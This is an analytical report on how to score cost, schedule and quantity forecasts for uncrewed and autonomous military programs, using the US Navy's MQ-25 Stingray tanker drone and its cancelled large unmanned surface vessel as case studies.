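# Cost and schedule forecasts for uncrewed and autonomous programs: what was promised, what happened, and what it says about AI deployment dates

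## How program forecasts are made and how to score them

Governments and companies that build drones, robotic ships and self-driving cars publish forecasts of when those machines will enter service, how many there will be and what they will cost. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no person aboard, whether a remote operator or its own software steers it. An autonomous system's software makes the moment-to-moment decisions without a human operator. Some systems are both. However, a remotely controlled drone is uncrewed but not autonomous, and a robotaxi (a self-driving car used for paid rides) is autonomous even when it carries a passenger.

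Most of these forecasts concern deployment, meaning regular use in the world, rather than capability, which is what a system can do in tests. A prototype that flies well over a test range may still be years away from regular use by a squadron that can maintain it.

### Who issues the forecasts

In the US military, the main forecast comes from the program office, the team that manages the purchase of one system. The office needs a forecast to win approval, plan budgets and hold its contractor accountable. Its numbers feed into a baseline, the approved cost, schedule, quantity and performance goals against which auditors and Congress later measure the program. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major program normally cannot commit money to full development without a baseline.

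Program offices want their programs to go ahead, so the Pentagon also has independent estimators work out the cost of each major program afresh. Slides by ICEAA (2025), the professional association of cost estimators, list a comparison with an independent estimate and an analysis of risk and uncertainty among the marks of a credible forecast.

Schedules get much less of this scrutiny. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that serves the Pentagon, points out that officials take independent cost estimates seriously but don't give doubts about dates the same attention. Tate (2016) writes in *Acquisition Cycle Time* that the first schedule of a major program is often a constraint from outside rather than an estimate. The Air Force planned one version of its Global Hawk drone around the retirement of the U-2 spy plane. The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle had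 a delivery date for its first production vehicle before anyone had settled on a design concept. Readers who score such dates as forecasts should know that they are wishes or deadlines.

Contractors forecast to win work, and the dates in their bids become contract terms. Company executives speak to investors, customers and recruits, often on a stage or an earnings call, so their forecasts are easy to find. Scoring them is hard because no statute like the baseline law requires executives to define the event they are predicting or to report when the date moves.

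### The terms of a baseline

For each goal, a baseline usually gives an objective, which is the value the user wants and expects, and a threshold, which is the worst value the user will accept. In the 2018 baseline for the MQ-25, the US Navy's carrier tanker drone, nearly every threshold date is six months after its objective, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) MQ-25 Stingray* (2019), part of the Pentagon's regular reporting to Congress on major programs. The baseline doesn't give a probability for either date.

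The most important milestone for deployment is initial operational capability (IOC), the date when a first unit has the system in usable form and can operate and maintain it. Low-rate production, a small early batch that gets the factory going and supplies machines for testing, comes before or around IOC. Full-rate production normally waits for the results of those tests, so an announcement that a system is "in production" may refer to only a handful of vehicles.

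Unit cost is measured in two ways. Procurement unit cost is the money for buying the systems divided by the number bought. Program acquisition unit cost adds the cost of development and any special construction, then divides the total by the number of all fully equipped units. The second figure can be far higher for a drone with a long development and a short production run, so a comparison of forecast and outcome has to use the same measure for both.

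Costs must also be compared in the prices of a common year. Then-year dollars are prices as paid in each year, including inflation; constant dollars remove inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains in *Inflation Adjustments* that estimators normally work in constant dollars, while budgets must use the dollars of the year in which the money is spent. Then-year dollars can hide real cost growth. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the unit cost of the F/A-18E/F fighter rose from $94.6 million to $94.9 million in then-year dollars, or about 0.3 percent, but from $70.2 million to $96.0 million in 2005 dollars, or 37 percent. The early then-year figure included a large allowance for future inflation, and real cost growth used it up.

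### Three ratios

Three measures put a forecast beside its outcome:

- Schedule ratio = (actual date − date of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − date of forecast)
- Cost ratio = actual or latest estimated cost ÷ forecast cost, in constant dollars where possible
- Quantity ratio = number delivered by the target date ÷ number promised for that date

A perfect forecast scores 1 on each ratio. Lateness and overspending push the first two above 1, and a shortfall in deliveries pushes the quantity ratio below 1.

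Suppose a navy forecasts in January 2020 that a robotic patrol boat will reach IOC in January 2024, with 20 boats delivered by then at a total cost of $400 million. The boats reach IOC in January 2026. Only five have arrived by January 2024, and all 20 eventually cost $520 million in 2020 dollars. The schedule ratio is six years over four, or 1.5. The cost ratio is 1.3 and the quantity ratio is 0.25. The slip, which is the time between the forecast date and the actual date, is two years. Slip is easier to picture, but only the ratio shows that a two-year slip is a much smaller miss on a ten-year forecast than on a one-year forecast.

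Defense analysts already use similar measures. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares a program's actual time from start to IOC with the time its managers estimated at the start. Growth of 50 percent over that estimate is a schedule ratio of 1.5. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) defines cost growth as the ratio of a program's last reported estimate to its baseline.

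The quantity ratio is stricter than its nearest precedent. McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, computed the share of the baseline quantity that the Pentagon eventually bought, regardless of when it arrived. The median across 162 completed programs was 100 percent, and 24 programs fell below half. A program can score 100 percent on McNicol's measure and only 0.25 on the quantity ratio, as the invented patrol boat does. The quantity ratio is the relevant number for someone who planned around the promised date.

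### Four scoring traps

The most common way to make a late program look better is to measure it against a newer baseline. When a program can no longer meet its baseline, officials approve a new one, and reported growth goes back to zero. GAO found that the Pentagon had reported a 0.33 percent fall in the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter over the four months since its latest baseline, but the cost had risen 72 percent over the 143 months since the first. The program had been through 14 new baselines. New baselines are legitimate, since managers need goals they can still reach, but a score measured from the latest one hides earlier growth. If the invented navy had approved a new IOC date of January 2026 in January 2023, its boat would have been scored as on time, with a schedule ratio of 1.0.

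In 2006 Congress dealt with part of the problem by writing an "original" baseline estimate into law. Under the resulting tests, described in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Pentagon must report unit cost growth of 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original. At 25 or 50 percent, respectively, it must justify the program afresh or end it. But these cost tests don't cover schedules, and the U.S. Code still lets a revised baseline replace the original once growth has passed the higher limit. The safe practice is to score the earliest full forecast and treat each later one as a new forecast with its own starting date.

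A program can also declare a milestone met without delivering what the milestone originally required. The Air Force declared initial operational capability for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the program had still not delivered the set of aircraft and equipment that its plan required, and GAO listed it among the programs without a new date for initial capability. The forecast was about the original goal, which had not been met despite the declaration. Car companies have even more room to redefine milestones, because "launch" may mean a public service or a few invited riders, and an employee may still sit behind the wheel. "Driverless" should mean that no employee is in the car.

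A change in quantity can make cost growth look smaller or larger, depending on whether total or unit cost is measured. When the Army cut its Comanche helicopter program from 1,213 aircraft to 650, total cost fell from $37.9 billion to $32.9 billion, a ratio of 0.87, which looks like a saving. Unit cost rose from $31.3 million to $50.6 million, a ratio of 1.62. Much of that rise came from the cut itself, because the fixed cost of development was spread over about half as many aircraft. GAO objected that the Pentagon left this effect out when it decided whether a program had breached the legal limits, so Congress could not see what its money was buying. McNicol, by contrast, adjusts final unit cost to the original quantity, which makes it a fair test of the estimators. The unadjusted figure is still the right one for measuring what the buyer paid for each unit.

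An unfinished program yields only a minimum slip. If the patrol boat had still not reached IOC in December 2026, 83 months would have passed against a forecast of 48, for a schedule ratio of at least 1.73 and a slip of at least 35 months. Dropping unfinished programs removes the most delayed ones. GAO puts the Pentagon's average time from program start to IOC at just over 12 years, and warns that this average omits six programs that have not yet set a new date. Official dates for unfinished programs may also be unreliable. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine has a reported IOC delay of six months, but by the program's own estimate the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule.

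Cancellations also distort the data. The accounts show the Army's termination of its M-10 Booker combat vehicle as a 62 percent fall in cost. McNicol found that 58 of the 312 major programs that entered full development between 1965 and 2009 were cancelled. Tate notes that these programs would tend to have taken longer than average, so leaving them out makes programs look faster overall. A cancelled program has no schedule ratio, but it does have a quantity ratio, which is zero if nothing reached the user by the promised date. The reason for a cancellation matters when judging the forecasters, because some programs were cancelled for lack of money rather than because of a bad estimate. Of McNicol's 58 cancellations, 32 fell in two periods when procurement budgets were shrinking, and only 10 of the 25 cancelled programs with usable data had cost growth of 50 percent or more.

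### Dates without probabilities

A forecast such as "IOC in 2024" gives a single date. A probability distribution gives the chances for a range of dates, such as 10 percent by 2023, 50 percent by 2025 and 90 percent by 2030. A distribution takes little extra work to produce and gives the reader much more information, but almost nobody publishes one.

A single forecast date does not identify which point in the distribution of possible dates the forecaster had in mind. The statistical paper *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that a single number can be evaluated properly only if the forecaster knows the scoring rule in advance or is told to report a particular quantity, such as the mean or the median. The choice of quantity matters for schedules because projects can run very late but seldom very early. Suppose a program has ten equally likely outcomes, taking four years in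 four of them, five years in three, seven in two and twelve in one. The most likely duration is four years, the median is five and the mean is 5.7. An office that announces the most likely duration will be late six times in ten, even if it estimated every probability correctly.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can check the calibration of a single date given without a probability, because if the system arrives late, the forecaster may have thought the date had a 50 percent chance or only a 10 percent chance. Even with a stated probability, one outcome would be weak evidence of calibration.

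A set of dates can be tested for bias. If the dates are medians, about half of the systems should arrive on time or early. Suppose 18 out of 20 arrive late. If each case were a fair coin toss, 18 or more late arrivals would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because programs that share a budget or supplier tend to slip together, but a large and persistent excess of late arrivals is still strong evidence of bias. This test treats the dates as medians because readers are likely to take them that way. An issuer who means "the earliest we could possibly do it" can say so when giving the date.

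Researchers have run this kind of test on costs. RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* reports a "systematic bias toward underestimating costs" in American weapons. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined a large sample of transport projects and concluded that error could not explain the underestimates. They blamed strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters knowingly shade a forecast to win approval, money or attention. The rival explanation is optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect things too soon, too cheaply or in too large numbers. Consistent underestimates alone cannot distinguish the two, because both produce the same pattern of late projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached their conclusion by weighing technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, which is much more contestable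 than finding the bias.

Optimism can also be measured before the outcome is known. Tate takes the average duration of past programs of the same type (a reference class, which can also be used to correct a new forecast), subtracts the new program's estimate, and divides by the average. A six-year estimate is 25 percent optimistic if the average is eight years. Programs that were more optimistic by this measure slipped more, and their percentage growth exceeded their percentage optimism. Tate suspects that a deeper problem or a cascade of delays caused the extra growth. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, though. If the six-year program takes the average eight years, it has grown by 33 percent, because growth is the two-year difference divided by the six-year estimate instead of the eight-year average.

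## The MQ-25 carrier tanker drone

The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed aircraft that the US Navy is buying to refuel its fighters in the air. It will take off from an aircraft carrier and deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles away. F/A-18 fighters currently do this job for one another, which wears them out and takes them away from combat missions. Boeing builds the aircraft, Lockheed Martin supplies the software for the control station, and the Navy fits the two together. The Stingray is autonomous in a limited sense. On its first flight it followed a preset mission plan and responded to commands from the ground, according to Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026).

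The Navy began work on a carrier-based combat drone in 1999 and switched to a tanker in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). It also simplified the job by setting two mandatory performance requirements instead of the six that are normal for a program of this size. The drone must work with the Navy's carriers and deliver the fuel. Boeing already had a prototype when it won the contract in 2018. Despite the modest goal and the head start, the schedule forecasts were off by years.

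### The 2018 dates and the outcomes

The Navy set the program's baseline in August 2018, the same month it awarded Boeing the development contract. The table takes the baseline dates from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022) and measures slips and ratios from the objective.

| Milestone | Objective | Threshold | Outcome | Slip | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
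| System design review | October 2019 | April 2020 | March 2020 | 5 months | 1.36 |
| First flight | September 2021 | March 2022 | April 2026 | 55 months | 2.49 |
| Low-rate production | February 2023 | August 2023 | Approval in May 2026 | 39 months | 1.72 |
| IOC | August 2024 | February 2025 | Expected February 2029 | 54 months | 1.75 |

The MQ-25 was forecast to reach first flight in 37 months, from August 2018 to September 2021. It took 92 months, about 2.5 times as long. Initial operational capability was forecast to take 72 months and will take 126, or 1.75 times as long, if the Navy meets its latest date. Measured against the threshold dates, the ratios fall to 2.1 and 1.6.

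The IOC ratio is provisional because the MQ-25 had not reached IOC by December 2026. By then 100 months had passed, so the ratio is at least 1.39 and the slip at least 28 months. Any higher estimate depends on the Navy's current forecast.

The February 2029 date for initial operational capability (IOC) assumes that flight testing, carrier trials and crew training will take no longer than planners expected in 2018. The 2018 plan allowed 35 months between first flight and IOC, and the current plan allows 34. The Navy has moved IOC by about as much as first flight slipped, so the whole delay so far arose before the aircraft flew.

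### Each new date for IOC

The Navy moved IOC up two years to 2024 when it awarded the contract, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-25 Award Covers 72 Vehicles, Moves Up IOC*. If the earlier target meant August 2026, keeping it would have made the expected slip 30 months instead of 54 and the ratio about 1.3. Nearly half of the slip therefore comes from the Navy's decision to shorten its schedule.

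The later dates come from Pentagon reports and budget documents. *Revised acquisition program baseline approved for Navy's MQ-25 Stingray* (Shepherd, 2024) covers the 2024 revision. The news outlet SOFX (2026) reported that initial operational capability (IOC) was then due in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which runs from April to June 2027.

| Forecast made | IOC date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
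| Before August 2018 | 2026 | Original plan |
| August 2018 | August 2024, or February 2025 at the latest | Navy speeds up the program |
| 2022 | September 2025 | Late delivery of the first test aircraft |
| December 2022 report | July 2026 | Supplier problems and a new assembly method |
| 2024 revised baseline | April to June 2027 | Redesign work and a cut in procurement funds |
| April 2026 | February 2029 | Technical risk in production, a changed production schedule and a strike |

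As expected, the Navy's forecasts improved in absolute terms as IOC got closer, but their proportional error barely changed. The December 2022 report put IOC 43 months away, and the current date makes it 74, a ratio of 1.72. The revised baseline of late 2024 put IOC at most 30 months away, and the current date makes it 50, a ratio of 1.67. Both ratios depend on the same unconfirmed IOC date, so they aren't independent evidence, and both will rise if IOC slips again.

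In August 2022 the program office expected its first test aircraft between October and December 2023, 14 to 16 months later. The parts were already on the factory floor, but the aircraft didn't arrive until May 2025. That took 33 months, more than twice as long as forecast.

### Why sources disagree about the delay

Published accounts of the same slip range from under two years to five. Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) describes the February 2029 date as roughly five years past the original deadline, counting from 2024. The Congressional Research Service gives four years, based on a Pentagon report that evidently counted from the threshold date, since February 2025 is exactly four years before February 2029. Counted from the objective date, the slip is four and a half years.

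The original date for first flight has the same ambiguity. The August 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing gives it as 2021, which is the objective date, while the Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2025) gives the threshold date of 2022.

Some reports give shorter delays because they measure from later target dates. In July 2026, GAO reported a delay of two and a half years. That implies a target of August 2026, counting back from February 2029, which is close to the IOC date in earlier Pentagon reports. SOFX's "nearly two-year slip" is measured from the 2027 estimate. These figures are all correct, but only delays measured from 2024 or 2025 show how accurate the Navy's 2018 forecasts were.

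### The 2019 flight

A Stingray flew in September 2019, two years ahead of the baseline date for first flight. For two reasons, that flight doesn't count toward the schedule ratio. If it did, the ratio would be 0.35 and the program would look very successful.

The aircraft, known as T1, was Boeing's own demonstrator. *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists differences from the Navy's design in internal structure, fuel system, communications and network architecture. Boeing also flew T1 from its own ground station, but the baseline defines first flight as one controlled by the Navy's mission control system, which runs Lockheed Martin's software.

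In June 2021, T1 refueled an F/A-18 in flight, and that December it went aboard the carrier USS George H.W. Bush for a demonstration. These tests showed that the refueling idea worked, but they couldn't show that the aircraft the Navy was buying would fly or that the Navy's own controllers could operate it.

In December 2022, the Navy had no aircraft of its own to test, so it changed the criteria for its production decision to let it rely on T1 data from 2019 to 2021. DOT&E judged that evidence inadequate because T1 differed in design from the aircraft the Navy was buying, DOT&E staff had not observed the flights, and the Navy had not planned them as an assessment for the production decision.

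### Where the time went

By the December 2022 report, the estimate for first flight had already moved to August 2024. That was 35 of the eventual 55 months. In its notes on Boeing's contract, the Pentagon named four causes:

- Boeing paused the design on purpose to improve its weight and strength.
- Faulty parts got past inspection, and Boeing had to find the cause and replace them.
- Engineers redesigned the protection against lightning.
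- The COVID-19 pandemic held up several suppliers.

The report also blamed Boeing's management of its suppliers and the time workers needed to learn a new assembly method, in which precisely drilled parts fit together with few fixtures. Nobody could have put the pandemic in a 2018 schedule, but the other three problems are ordinary difficulties in building a new aircraft and would have taken time in any year.

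Growth in requirements explains little of the gap between the forecasts and the results. The two mandatory requirements did not change, and in the December 2022 estimate the aircraft was still expected to deliver 16,000 pounds of fuel, 2,000 more than the minimum. The main change in what the Navy wanted came in October 2020, when it replaced the planned ground control stations with new models.

Program officials later told GAO about similar problems with wire testing and vibration monitoring on the first test aircraft, and with qualifying parts. Machinists at Boeing's St. Louis plant went on strike from August to November 2025, which the program office estimated set the test aircraft production line back by seven months. That is at most an eighth of the IOC slip, and the first test aircraft had reached the Navy before the strike began.

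### Production before testing

A late program can protect its final date by cutting the time between milestones, as the MQ-25 program did. The 2018 baseline put first flight 17 months before the start of low-rate production. In the December 2022 estimates, production was scheduled to start in September 2023, 11 months before first flight. Operational testing, in which ordinary Navy crews try out the aircraft under realistic conditions, had been due to finish seven months before IOC. By December 2022, both were due in July 2026.

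The Pentagon's inspector general sent the Navy a notice of concern on January 26, 2023, before finishing its audit of the program, because the Navy planned to approve production by the end of February. Its *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-25 Stingray Program* (2023) explains that if the Navy starts building aircraft before testing one and the tests then find a fault, it must pay to fix both the design and the aircraft it has already built. The auditors also said that the program office had not validated the computer simulations it was relying on in place of flights, and they objected to the plan to declare IOC before operational testing.

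The Navy's acquisition chief replied on February 24 that the need was urgent, because the MQ-25 would extend the reach of carriers and was a step toward making 60 percent of their air wings uncrewed by 2040. The chief said the Navy would update its documents on risk but would not delay the program. Pentagon rules give officials this discretion. But skipping tests gets an aircraft to the fleet sooner only if the tests would have found nothing serious.

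In March 2023 the program office sent the auditors a new schedule with later dates for both production and initial operational capability (IOC). By the final audit in November, the Navy had said it was moving to a more traditional plan and would not seek production approval that year. The inspector general welcomed this but left all three recommendations unresolved, because the Navy had not said whether the new plan put testing before the production and IOC decisions.

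The Navy waited for a test flight before approving production of the MQ-25, which it would not have done under the 2022 schedule, but it did not wait for the test results. Its first test aircraft flew for about two hours on April 25, 2026, and the acting Navy secretary announced production approval 24 days later. The Navy expected to order three aircraft that summer, with options for eight more (Lobeda 2026, *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*). Developmental testing, which checks the aircraft against its specification, runs until early 2028, and GAO warns that problems found during it could raise costs and cause more delay.

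The auditors' second objection also remains relevant. The Navy expects flight tests to continue until September 2029, seven months after the IOC date. It also plans to use three of the development aircraft for the first deployment, according to Aviation Today (2026). Anyone judging the forecast in 2029 will have to check both when the Navy declares IOC and what it has in service at that point. DOT&E wants an operational assessment, including flights from a carrier, before then.

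### What the aircraft cost the Navy

The cost forecast looks much better. The 2018 baseline put the program at $12.6 billion in 2018 dollars for 76 aircraft, a program acquisition unit cost of $166.0 million. By the Pentagon's report of December 2023, that unit cost had risen only 0.66 percent in constant dollars, a cost ratio of 1.01. Procurement unit cost had risen 9.25 percent.

The gap between the two comes largely from a change in accounting. The baseline had four development aircraft and 72 procurement aircraft. The Navy later moved five aircraft from procurement to development, leaving 67 in procurement. Program unit cost was still averaged over all 76 aircraft, but procurement unit cost was now averaged over fewer. Dividing the original procurement budget of $8.77 billion by 67 instead of 72 raises the average from $121.8 million to $130.8 million, or 7.5 percent, without any change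 in spending.

The procurement budget grew slightly even though it covered five fewer aircraft. Procurement unit cost was 14.34 percent over the baseline at the time of the December 2022 report, which attributed part of the growth to obsolete parts and a more cautious allowance for risk. At 15 percent, the Navy would have had to notify Congress under the cost-growth law.

Program unit cost stayed flat because lower development costs offset most of the growth in procurement and military construction. In the December 2022 estimates, procurement was $839 million over the baseline and military construction was $234 million over. Development was $812 million under, even though the schedule had slipped by years and delays normally raise development costs.

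The likely explanation is that Boeing was paying for the delay. Under its fixed-price incentive contract, the Navy and Boeing share overruns up to a ceiling, and Boeing pays everything above it. The ceiling had risen from $805 million to $1,094 million by December 2022, after the Navy ordered extra test aircraft. By then Boeing expected the work to cost $2,255 million, which would leave it with a loss of about $1.16 billion. The Navy's program manager expected a loss of about $1.24 billion.

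Boeing's loss equaled about 7 percent of the program's estimated then-year cost at that time. The cost ratio of 1.01 therefore fairly reflects the Navy's cost but makes the forecast of the cost to build the aircraft look more accurate than it was. In April 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company's defense development programs needed no major new cost adjustments.

The Pentagon's April 2026 estimate was much higher, at $19.4 billion in total and $255.8 million per aircraft. The per-aircraft figure is 54 percent above the baseline's $166.0 million, but that comparison appears to mix two kinds of dollars. The Congressional Research Service gives the new figures without a price basis, and their size suggests they are in then-year dollars. GAO's estimate in fiscal 2025 dollars is $16.6 billion, or $218 million per aircraft. It excludes military construction, but that is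 far too small to explain the difference from the Pentagon's estimate.

The comparable December 2022 estimates, also in then-year dollars, were $16.5 billion in total and $216.6 million per aircraft. Unit cost has therefore risen by 18 percent in a little over three years, partly because of inflation on aircraft that the Navy will now buy later. GAO's measure of unit cost, which is meant to exclude inflation, rose by 4 percent in its 2025 assessment and by another 4 percent in 2026, partly because of material prices and the need to replace obsolete components.

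The Navy is also buying more slowly. In December 2022 it planned to order 23 production aircraft by the end of fiscal 2028. Aviation Week reports that it now plans to order 11 by then, with three in fiscal 2026, three in 2027 and five in 2028, followed by seven a year until 2031. Aviation Week puts the latest flyaway cost, which is the price of the aircraft without spares or support, at $181.6 million.

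These production prices are forecasts too, and the fixed-price contract has made them harder to check. Program officials told GAO that the contract had left them without data on what the aircraft cost to build. They are now trying to get better cost data as they begin to buy spare parts.

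## The US Navy's large and medium unmanned surface vessels

The MQ-25 is years late, but it is still the aircraft the Navy ordered in 2018. The Navy never ordered its large unmanned surface vessel, a ship that can sail without a crew. In 2019 it was planning two sizes of these vessels. The large one would be 200 to 300 feet long and displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons, about the size of a small frigate, and it might carry 16 to 32 missile tubes. The medium one would be under 200 feet long and carry mainly sensors and electronic equipment. The Navy wanted both so that it could spread its weapons and sensors across more ships instead of concentrating them in a few expensive ones.

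The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) suggests that "optionally or lightly manned" describes the large vessel more accurately than "unmanned", because a few sailors might sometimes be aboard while the Navy worked out the technology.

### The large vessel in successive budgets

Each Navy budget request comes with a spending plan for the next few fiscal years, so successive requests form a series of dated forecasts of the same purchase. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

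| Budget request | First purchase | Vessels planned | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2020 | 10 by fiscal 2024 | $2.7 billion, or $270 million each |
| Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | 1 in the first year | $315 million for the first |
| Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2027 | 6 by fiscal 2029 | $497.6 million for the first, then about $330 million each |
| Fiscal 2026 | No date | No number | No price |

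The Navy's planned first purchase moved further from the budget year with each request. In 2019 the Navy wanted to start buying in the budget year. The fiscal 2024 request scheduled the first purchase for one year after the budget year, and the fiscal 2025 request for two years after.

The Navy's estimated price for the first ship rose 58 percent between its fiscal 2024 and 2025 budget requests. Both estimates are in then-year dollars, but two more years of inflation would explain only a small part of the increase. The Navy never bought the ship, so neither estimate can be checked against an actual price.

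The fiscal 2026 row is blank because in 2025 the Navy merged the large and medium vessels into a new program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which would carry weapons or sensors in containers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), the Navy had not announced how many craft it would buy in total or each year, or how many firms would build them, though its force plans suggested as many as several dozen craft. The Navy cancelled this program too in 2026 and replaced it with a "marketplace" for medium vessels.

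The Navy's forecasts for the medium vessel erred in both directions. In July 2020 it gave L3 Technologies a $35 million contract for one prototype, with options for up to eight more vessels, according to *Navy Awards Contract for Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle Prototype* (2020), a release from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships. The Navy then wanted to fund a second prototype in fiscal 2023. By the fiscal 2025 request, it planned to buy no operational medium vessels through fiscal 2029, but it ordered 30 in September 2026. A plan for zero vessels has no quantity ratio, but the forecast was still far off.

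### Scoring a program that bought nothing

In its 2019 plan, the Navy promised to buy ten large vessels by the end of fiscal 2024. It bought none, so the quantity ratio is zero whether one counts orders or deliveries.

The four prototypes from Overlord, a project of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, probably should not count toward the ten ships in the 2019 plan, because those ships were additional to Overlord. Counting them would raise the ratio to 0.4. The office spent about $370 million on the prototypes over three years, including control software, and handed them to the Navy for experiments in early 2022.

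The schedule ratio is best left blank, as with other cancelled programs, because the Navy has stopped trying to buy the ship. The Navy published the plan in March 2019, and the first purchase was due by September 2020, at most 18 months later. By December 2026, 93 months had passed without a purchase, so the ratio would be at least 5.2.

The new medium vessels could be used to complete the schedule ratio for the large vessel only if they counted as the same product. There is some case for this, since GAO wrote in July 2026 that the new family of vessels includes some capabilities once planned for the large one. But Saronic's Marauder is 180 feet long and HII's ROMULUS is 190 feet, both below the large vessel's 200-foot minimum. If a smaller ship from a later program could fulfill the 2019 forecast, almost any abandoned program could be scored as late. The 2026 orders are better treated as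 the outcome of newer forecasts.

The Navy calls the new program the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems, nearly the same name as the program it ended through a merger in 2025. Someone who looks up "MUSV" in 2028 could easily credit the 2020 program with ships it never bought.

The Navy did send prototypes to sea. It had been experimenting with Sea Hunter, a smaller prototype, since 2019, and Ranger, one of the Overlord vessels, crossed Pacific waters during a fleet exercise in September 2023. Like Boeing's MQ-25 demonstrator, these voyages are evidence of capability but not of deployment.

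In January 2026, the officer whose command was bringing the vessels into the fleet said that Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk would stop being experimental and deploy that year, starting within a month (Military Times, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026). Seahawk would join a carrier strike group. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* identified the carrier as the Theodore Roosevelt and the deployment as the first of its kind. At the end of October, Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported a drone vessel's first deployment. At least one vessel therefore deployed in the forecast year, but about eight months later than forecast.

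### Why the Navy never bought the large vessel

Congress deliberately slowed the program. The Navy wanted to buy the ships on an accelerated schedule because it saw an urgent need to keep up with China. When the defense committees reviewed the budgets for fiscal 2020 to 2022, they doubted that the plan left enough time to develop the technology and work out how the fleet would use the ships. They were particularly worried about whether the engines would run reliably across an ocean and whether the software was mature enough to sail the ship, and they wrote provisions into their bills to address these concerns.

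Congress also cut funding for the Navy's large uncrewed ships and submarines and the technology behind them, providing $238.9 million of the $579.9 million the Navy requested for fiscal 2021, or 41 percent (O'Rourke 2021, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*). The Navy revised its plan to allow more time before serial production and began testing the propulsion equipment on land.

These cuts make it unfair to blame the whole delay on the Navy's estimators. The planned first purchase slipped seven years between the fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2025 requests. Five of those years had been added by the fiscal 2024 request, after Congress had intervened in three budgets in a row. The Navy added the last two itself, saying it wanted to avoid the risk of setting requirements, writing design specifications and testing machinery all at once. The committees had raised a similar concern, which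 suggests that they were right to worry.

Full funding probably would not have delivered the ships on time either. The Orca robotic submarine has run about five years late, even though its first five vehicles were funded in fiscal 2019.

Changing requirements were a separate cause. The Navy replaced its plan for a missile ship and a smaller sensor ship with a single craft that could carry missiles or sensors in containers. The medium program that followed combines the main requirements of both earlier vessels, and its planned missions include hunting submarines. By 2026 the Navy no longer wanted the ship in its 2019 purchase forecast.

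In September 2025 the Navy secretary paused all new purchasing decisions and contracts for robotic systems while officials worked out a plan to reorganize how the Navy manages them. They were still working on the plan in January 2026.

GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) reviewed the Navy's plan to spend $4.3 billion on 21 uncrewed ships and submarines over five years. That figure left out much of the cost of using them, including operations and maintenance and the data storage and software for their artificial intelligence. GAO asked the Navy for a rough estimate of the full cost. As of September 2024, the Navy did not intend to produce one until the programs entered a formal acquisition process, which might be several years away.

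The missing estimate of operating costs probably didn't delay the first purchase by itself, but it made the forecast less useful, because Congress was deciding whether to buy a fleet of robotic ships without knowing what it would cost to run. GAO made seven recommendations in 2022. By September 2024, the Navy had fully carried out none of them, though GAO had withdrawn one as out of date.

### The Navy's case for changing course

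Navy officials say experience with the prototypes led them to drop the large vessel. They told GAO that the medium prototypes were more capable than expected and could be used for more missions. The new program keeps some of the technology developed for the large ship.

If that is right, the delay kept the Navy from spending $2.7 billion on ten ships of a kind it no longer wants. The Overlord prototypes cost about a seventh of that. GAO also recommends trying several cheap vessels before committing to one, and the officials said the new program would make this easier than the old one did.

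However, it's hard to check how much the Navy learned from the prototypes. GAO found in 2022 that the Navy's criteria for moving a prototype to the next phase were "vague and subjective." Without a standard set in advance, almost any result can be described afterward as a lesson. The Navy might have dropped the large vessel because of what happened at sea, because its price was rising, or because Congress kept objecting. The public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

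The Navy may have been right to change course, even though its forecast was bad. It would not have promised ten finished ships within five years if its plan had left room for prototypes to change the design. It made that promise in the same year it set up a squadron to work out how to use such ships.

### The marketplace and its first orders

Under the new approach, companies bring designs they have already developed and take on much of the risk. The Navy checks each firm's business model, design, readiness to manufacture, and performance at sea, and can then buy or lease vessels from those that qualify. It also plans to use commercial shipbuilding standards where possible so that more shipyards can compete.

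The vessels must travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, carrying up to 25 metric tons of payload, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). In May 2026, the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies from about two dozen contenders for tests at sea, with $15 million for each one that finished. The tests were scheduled for June to October, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program*.

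The Navy announced the winners on September 29, slightly ahead of that schedule. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reports that Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic will build ten vessels each, at an average of $40 million. The tests had covered how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, whether it followed the international rules for avoiding collisions, and whether it could complete a long mission. The Navy has already requested proposals for a second round.

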